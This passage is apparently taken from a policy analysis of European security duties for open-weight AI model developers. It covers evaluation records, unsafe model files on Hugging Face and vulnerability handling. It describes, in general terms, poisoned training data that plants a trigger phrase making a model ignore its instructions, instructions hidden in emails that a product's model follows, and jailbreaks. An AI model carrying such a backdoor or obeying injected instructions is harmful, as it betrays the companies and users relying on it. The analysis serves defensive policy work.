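- which model they tested, and through which provider or software;
- the settings;
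- the scores, including whether a higher or lower number is better.

A separate file can hold the prompts and answers. The record marks an unknown setting as missing instead of filling in a default. Contributors can't edit an accepted record, but they can openly correct or retract it. The database therefore keeps both of LLaMA's MMLU scores, with the details that explain the difference.

By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Converters can read the output of three common testing programs, so evaluators who use those programs don't have to fill in another form. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that contributors can also send a score to the model's Hugging Face page, with a link back to the full record. Both developers and outsiders can do this.

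The format covers most of the minimum record above, but it identifies a model only by its developer and name, which can't distinguish two revisions of the same weights. Adding a hash would let an AIBOM and a test result refer to the same file.

A good format doesn't help much if evaluators leave it mostly empty. Reuel and colleagues grouped 101,955 published results from this database by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of the groups, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the limit on answer length from 95.6%. The researchers required only these two settings for ordinary tests, so even the remaining 3.5% may lack other details that matter, such as the hardware.

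For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave 16.6% on average. Some of the missing settings may be in papers or on web pages that the converters don't read, but a company that relied on the structured records would not have them.

Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. People may be more likely to repeat a test if they doubt the first result, so these cases aren't a random sample, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single report. Encouragingly, only 0.8% of safety benchmarks had results from developers alone, compared with 15.1% of benchmarks for AI agents.

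Signed test results for open-weight models still seem to be at the demonstration stage. Nathanson and colleagues ran automatic checks on a quantised copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and saved the results of the file checks as signed records. The checks blocked a file in an unsafe format and another in which the researchers had changed a single byte.

Their tests of the model's behaviour were less convincing. In a trial with a sample of 30, a test for contaminated data scored 0.646, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The researchers treat such results as a reason to investigate further, not as certification.

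### Which results could a company act on?

The company can make some decisions with an imperfect record. How it should respond depends mainly on which files the evaluator tested and whether the result was good or bad.

| What the record shows | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| The exact model failed a test, and the record includes the settings | Repeat the test, then add a safeguard or choose another model |
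| The base model failed a test | Run the same test on the derivative before using it |
| The exact model passed an outsider's test in a similar setup | Count this in the model's favour and repeat part of the test |
| The base model passed a test | Assume nothing about the derivative |
| A score with no settings or evaluator | Use it at most to draw up a shortlist |
| A specific known limitation | Check whether it affects the product |
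| No known limitations | Assume nothing, because the publisher may not have looked |

Repeating part of a test can take little effort. The company could send 50 of the laboratory's 400 emails through its finished product, with its own prompt and filters in place. If the 3% rate applied, one or two attacks would succeed. If ten did, the company would know that the published result didn't describe its product and would have ten examples to work on.

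## Should open-weight developers have duties like those of stewards?

Suppose the customer-service company runs 50 test emails through its finished product, and ten of the attacks succeed. If this counts as a vulnerability in a component, the CRA requires the company to report it to whoever maintains the model. But if the laboratory is neither a manufacturer nor a steward, and its model has no systemic risk, neither the CRA nor the AI Act requires it to act on the report. A steward's duties would at least require it to have a policy for handling vulnerabilities, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks. How much these duties would help depends on what is wrong with the model.

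### What counts as a vulnerability in a model?

A laboratory might hear about three very different flaws:

- Unsafe loading code: the model's files can run commands on the computer of anyone who opens them, through a mistake or because an attacker hid the commands there.
- Planted behaviour: somebody slipped poisoned examples into the training data, and the model now ignores its instructions when it reads a certain phrase.
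- Failing safeguards: a series of prompts gets the model to do something its safety training should prevent, such as writing malware.

The European Union's CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw of a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". If a model release is a product, unsafe loading code clearly fits this definition. Such flaws can also be listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a worldwide catalogue that numbers software flaws, including the PyTorch flaw described earlier. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) describes another, in the AI library Keras, that let a model run code despite the library's security features. A CVE number identifies the flaw in the library, though, not each model file that exploits it. A malicious file is more like a virus than a vulnerability, and the remedy is to delete it.

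The planted phrase probably counts as a vulnerability too. A recital calls data poisoning and adversarial attacks "AI specific vulnerabilities" and refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how a system behaves. The recital covers only high-risk AI systems, but a poisoned model has the same flaw wherever a company uses it.

Whether a failed safeguard counts as a vulnerability depends on who bypasses it. If an outsider hides instructions in an email and a company's product follows them, the outsider has changed the behaviour of someone else's system. If a criminal downloads the model and asks it for malware, the malware may do a lot of harm, but the criminal is using their own copy on their own computer and hasn't broken into anyone's product.

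NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* opposes CVE numbers for nearly all flaws in models. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. An attacker can extract data by sending clever queries through the site, but the database works as designed, and the flaw is in the site. NVIDIA argues that a manipulated model is likewise only doing what its weights make it do, and that the application around it should control what reaches it. A CVE number would add little because all models are open to such attacks. The one exception is deliberate poisoning, which affects identifiable weights and may therefore deserve a number.

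NVIDIA publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in keeping their flaws out of the catalogue. Its argument works for weaknesses that all models share, but it is less convincing for a specific attack that works on one base model and, as *One Leak Away* suggests, probably on its fine-tunes too. If that attack had an identifier, the customer-service company could find out whether it was exposed, even if all it could do was add a filter or switch models. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) had already explored what would have to change if flaws in machine-learning algorithms and individual models received CVE numbers, and the question is still open.

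A severity score for jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards, may be ready before an agreed catalogue. Anthropic is drafting the score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. It would rate jailbreaks much as an existing system rated the PyTorch flaw 9.3. The score would help a company decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, but the company would still need to know which models each one affects.

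The CRA provides another reason to look at the application. Manufacturers should sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If every known way to manipulate a language model counted as one, hardly anyone could sell a product containing such a model. But a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions, which depend on the product. An assistant with no access to customer files can't leak them, even if it follows malicious instructions in an email. An authority could therefore accept a product built on a manipulable model if the company had limited what the model could access.

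| Flaw | Vulnerability under the CRA? | CVE number? | Can anyone fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading code | Yes | Yes, for the faulty software | Yes, by updating the code, converting the file or deleting it |
| Phrase planted in training | Probably | Possibly | In part, by retraining or replacing the model and redoing its derivatives |
| Safeguard that an outsider gets round | Probably, in the finished product | Disputed | In part, with filters and fewer permissions |
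| Safeguard that the model's own user gets round | Probably not | Disputed | Not in copies that people already have |

### How many unsafe files are on Hugging Face?

Unsafe loading code is the easiest of these flaws to count, but the published figures measure different things.

| Count | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, earlier scan | More than 400,000 models | 3,354 could run code (0.8%), and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe |
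| Protect AI, April 2025 | 4.47 million versions in 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models |
| JFrog (2025) | Models that Hugging Face labelled unsafe after scanning their Pickle files | More than 96% were false alarms |
| Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO* | 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 | 929 (9.3%) contained files in the unsafe Pickle format |

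CMS cites the roughly 350,000 findings as a sign that the risk is no longer theoretical. However, Protect AI flags any file that could run arbitrary code, whatever its author intended. The findings come from about 3.7% of the repositories, and the count doesn't show how many of those repositories contain an attack.

JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it benefits from pointing out false alarms. But Qin and colleagues had a similar result on a smaller scale. All 21 Pickle files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe were harmless. The team also inspected 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and found nothing malicious. Many of the false alarms came from image-recognition models that are rebuilt with a common Python function. Attackers use the same function, so a scanner that looks only for its name can't distinguish these models from malicious ones.

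Scanners also miss real threats. JFrog found a model labelled safe that downloaded and opened a second, malicious model when somebody loaded it. CMS describes a trick called nullifAI, which avoids detection by compressing a file in an unusual format.

When malicious files are rare, even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one Pickle file in 1,000 is malicious. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged about 25% of harmless files in the test by Qin and colleagues, so it would raise about 250 false alarms for each malicious file. The researchers' own scanner missed none of the 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones, but it would still raise about seven false alarms for each malicious file.

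It would be simpler to stop publishing Pickle files than to scan them. The most popular one in the sample is from an OpenAI model with 7.2 million monthly downloads, and NVIDIA and IBM also publish popular ones. These companies could easily convert their files to a safer format, and a duty to do so would remove much of the need for scanning.

### What could each duty achieve?

Article 24's duties would mostly require a laboratory to prepare for problems and respond to them, since the article doesn't oblige a steward to repair anything itself.

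| Duty | Unsafe loading code | Planted behaviour | Failing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy | Publish only safe formats and sign the files | Check where training data comes from and keep hashes of it | Test before release and publish the limits |
| Vulnerability handling | Correct the code and name the affected versions | Investigate, name the affected versions and publish a corrected one | Suggest filters and improve the next version |
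| Cooperation with authorities | Hand over the file and the fix | Share relevant training records | Share test results |
| Reporting | Works as for other software | Applies once an attacker has used the phrase | Rarely applies when people misuse their own copies |

The security policy looks the most useful, because much of it takes effect before anyone finds a flaw. A laboratory could provide an address for security reports, promise an answer within a set time and publish notices that list affected models by hash. Companies could then search these notices automatically, and the laboratory would not need to know who its users are.

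A reporting duty would achieve much less. Under the CRA's definition, it covers only flaws that an attacker has used on a system without the owner's permission, which excludes criminals who run the model on their own computers. A laboratory can't see inside other companies' products, so it would usually learn of a reportable attack only if one of those companies told it.

Cooperation matters most in the case of the planted phrase. With the laboratory's training records, an authority could look for the poisoned documents and warn other developers who used the same dataset. But the authority can't fine a steward that refuses to help, and a laboratory that had itself planted the phrase would have a strong reason to refuse.

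### Why can't a developer recall a model?

When the laboratory corrects its base model, it can replace the files on its own page and post a warning there, but it can't delete copies others have downloaded or update the small team's fine-tune. The CRA requires manufacturers to withdraw or recall products they can't make compliant, but withdrawing or recalling weights would affect only new downloads.

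Old versions of open-source libraries remain available, as released model weights do. Anyone can still download the vulnerable version of torch, and the CRA lets manufacturers keep public archives of old software if they warn users about the risks. A manufacturer may also limit its fixes to the latest version, as long as users of older ones can move to it without paying for the new version or for adapting their hardware or software. If irreversibility alone ruled out security duties, it would rule them out for libraries as well.

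Updating a model is harder than updating a library, though. A new release of torch should do the same job as the old one, so the company can usually install it and run its normal tests. A corrected model may answer thousands of ordinary questions differently, so the company would have to recheck its prompts and filters. A larger model may also need more powerful hardware. The small team would have to repeat its fine-tuning before the company could switch. Developers who copy a library into their own code face a similar problem, but they can usually replace the copied files without redoing their own work.

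The comparison with software libraries does not hold for misuse. A company that runs a vulnerable library has a reason to update because it is the likely victim of an attack, but someone who wants a model to write malware has a reason to keep the old version. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face. OpenAI delayed its open-weight gpt-oss for extra safety tests and tried fine-tuning it for malicious tasks before deciding that the release was acceptable, but hundreds of versions without safeguards still appeared.

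Open-weight developers can warn users but can't control them, which limits what the law can reasonably demand. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that developers can't prevent others from modifying public weights, and that monitoring, rate limits and watermarks fail once people run the model themselves.

Warnings can also help attackers who find users still running the old model. Researchers who discover a vulnerability ordinarily give the developer time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. But with open weights, many copies will remain unfixed however long the researcher waits. A laboratory could reduce the danger by publishing the affected hashes and a suggested filter while withholding the exact prompt.

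Permanence also helps the customer-service company. CMS points out that an update to a hosted model by its provider can undermine a product's security assumptions overnight. A downloaded model stays the same until the company changes it, so the company can test one version thoroughly and keep using it.

### The case for duties

Many products depend on a few base models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series dominate the use of open-weight models worldwide, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen. If either laboratory investigated a flaw properly and published the result, it could save hundreds of companies from doing the same work.

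A laboratory's notice won't reach users who don't know which base model they have, which is true of many fine-tunes today. This is a good reason to improve lineage records alongside any new duty. Concentration also supports duties only for the few developers whose models have many descendants, and not for the small team, whose model may have none.

Large firms also benefit from releasing models for free. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists some commercial motives, such as turning a competitor's main product into a cheap commodity or increasing demand for something else the firm sells. GitHub praises the CRA for allocating responsibility to those with the resources to act. GitHub means companies that use open source, but the same principle would cover a large laboratory that publishes it.

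inno3 makes the opposing argument about incentives. If contributing to open source brings the same obligations as selling a product, a company may decide to use other people's models without publishing its own. This is a strong objection to treating every publisher as a manufacturer. It is much weaker against a steward's duties, which don't include conformity assessment or fines.

The remaining argument is that only the laboratory can fully investigate its base model, because it has the training data, the logs and the earlier versions. If a researcher discovers that a phrase makes the model ignore its instructions, the laboratory may be able to find out how the phrase came to have that effect and which other models it affects.

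Outsiders can do part of this work, and open weights make it easier because anyone can test the model as often as they like without the laboratory's permission. They can't do that with a model behind a paid service. But testers can find that a phrase works without learning where it came from.

### The case against duties

Small developers may not have the staff or money to carry out steward duties, since open-source projects are often short of both. GitHub worries that companies preparing for the CRA will send demands to maintainers, who will then spend hours with lawyers before learning that they have no legal obligation to comply. A fine-tuner with one popular model could easily receive similar demands.

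The definition of a steward protects some developers by excluding individuals and anyone who doesn't support a project on a sustained basis. A legislator could also apply the duties only above a certain number of downloads or known derivatives. Both counts are easy to manipulate and miss private use, so the legislator would also need to consider the developer's size. Foundations or public agencies could provide a standard policy and a shared team to receive reports. GitHub generally prefers this kind of support to regulation and runs a fund for the security of open-source projects.

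Another worry is that developers will stop releasing models. De Gregorio argues that broad liability and monitoring rules favour closed models by placing a disproportionate burden on open-weight developers, who can't see how people use their models. During the AI Act negotiations, GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* presented a similar argument from a coalition that included Hugging Face, EleutherAI and LAION. The coalition feared that lawmakers would regulate projects at the start of the supply chain as if they were commercial products.

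So far, the AI Act has not stopped large releases. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and developers have continued to publish capable models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro even after the Commission could impose fines. The Act may still have led some developers to hold back models that nobody heard about, but these releases make a mass withdrawal over a steward's lighter duties seem unlikely.

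The duties would be harder to enforce outside the EU. Most of the leading open-weight laboratories are Chinese or American, and a market surveillance authority has little power over a steward in Beijing that it can't fine. European developers might then be the only ones to comply, which would put them at a disadvantage.

The EU can, however, regulate the companies that sell products there. These companies must exercise due diligence when they choose components, so they could prefer laboratories that accept security reports and publish notices. A foreign laboratory that wanted European business would then have a reason to comply. This pressure works only if companies have comparable models to choose from, and a company that needs the best Chinese model may use it even if its developer has no security policy.

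Finally, duties could produce records without protecting anyone. A laboratory can write an excellent policy and still ignore the emails it receives. SBOM mandates have already raised fears of box-ticking, and no one has yet measured a security benefit from them.

Lawmakers could respond by requiring a few actions that others can check. Anyone can see whether a laboratory publishes its models in safe file formats and identifies affected models by hash. A researcher who reports a flaw knows how long the laboratory took to reply. If authorities collected this information, they could find out within a few years whether each duty changed anything, and drop those that didn't.

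### Comparing the policy options

The proposals differ in who has to act, and none has direct evidence that it would make open-weight models safer.

| Option | Who acts | Main cost | Evidence so far | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | Companies that build products | Each company investigates the same base model | The CRA's main rules have yet to start | NVIDIA's focus on applications points this way |
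| Clarify that the CRA covers weights | European Commission | Some developers may become manufacturers | Legal uncertainty, but no data on results | GitHub and inno3 want clearer guidance, not necessarily this answer |
| Extend stewardship beyond the CRA | EU lawmakers, then developers | New legislation and a policy for each steward | None, because stewards' duties start in December 2027 | inno3 |
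| Voluntary attestation | Commission, then anyone willing to pay | Assessments of each version | No programme yet | GitHub sees it as an opportunity |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Hugging Face and similar sites | Scanning and false alarms | Scanners catch some unsafe files but make many errors | Protect AI and JFrog promote scanning, not a legal duty |
| More duties on companies that integrate models | Companies that build products | Records and tests for each model | A plausible mechanism from SBOMs | GitHub broadly favours placing the burden on companies that benefit |
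| Release conditions tiered by risk | AI safety institutes and developers | Evaluations and restricted access | No agreed thresholds, and safeguards at an early stage | Centre for Future Generations |

Leaving the law unchanged works best for flaws that a company can contain through the design of its product. The customer-service company can limit the damage from instructions hidden in emails by restricting which files the model can open. But it would struggle to find a planted phrase, because it can't test every combination of words. Without help from the laboratory, every company that uses the model has the same problem.

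Guidance from the Commission would have to settle both whether weights are software and whether they count as source code. If it declared them software without accepting them as source code, laboratories that sell hosted access might become manufacturers, with the full set of duties. inno3 also wants the AI Office and national authorities to interpret "commercial activity" in the same way under the CRA, the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive.

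inno3's proposal to extend stewardship is partly meant to protect contributors. It would recognise companies that contribute to shared digital resources as different from commercial publishers, and create a single "compliance passport" across the laws. For a company that would otherwise be a manufacturer, this could reduce its obligations. For a laboratory with almost no security duties today, it would add some. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute over whether weights are software by writing a steward's duties into the AI Act, which already covers models. They would have to decide whether to keep the CRA's exemption from fines, since the AI Act has no equivalent for open-weight developers.

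Under a voluntary attestation programme, manufacturers could share the cost of assessing a popular base model. The assessor could check the file format, signatures and process for handling reports. The result would apply only to the version assessed, not to its fine-tunes. The CRA's programme would be limited to free and open-source software, which would again raise the question about source code. De Gregorio suggests stronger incentives, such as grants or protection from liability for developers who follow good practice. Grants seem safer, because protection from liability could leave an injured person without compensation.

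Hosting platforms can act on a file for everyone who downloads it from them. Hugging Face already scans public repositories with its own and partners' tools. The law could require it to warn the publishers of declared derivatives when a laboratory reports a flaw in the base model. This would need new legislation, since hosting software doesn't by itself count as placing it on the market under the CRA. Such a duty would do little about planted phrases, which file scanners aren't designed to find, or about copies on other sites.

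Companies that integrate models already carry most of the responsibility under the CRA. The most useful addition would be an explicit rule that their SBOMs must list each model with its hash. CMS advises businesses to identify which models run in their products, including each model's origin and version. A company that knows this can use a laboratory's notice when one appears.

Tiered release is the only option here that applies before publication, while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes develop risk thresholds and testing methods. Most models could remain open, but those above a threshold would need stronger evidence of safety. Some might go only to verified researchers, as some medical databases do, or run in a controlled environment where users can't copy the weights. Developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring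 and infrastructure for as long as they offered that access.

Tiering deals with misuse much better than a steward's duties can, but it depends on agreement that doesn't yet exist. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If the EU alone set thresholds, people could still download the same weights from elsewhere. Tiering also wouldn't help much with ordinary security. The laboratory's small base model would almost certainly stay in the most open tier, and the customer-service company would still need someone to tell it about the planted phrase.
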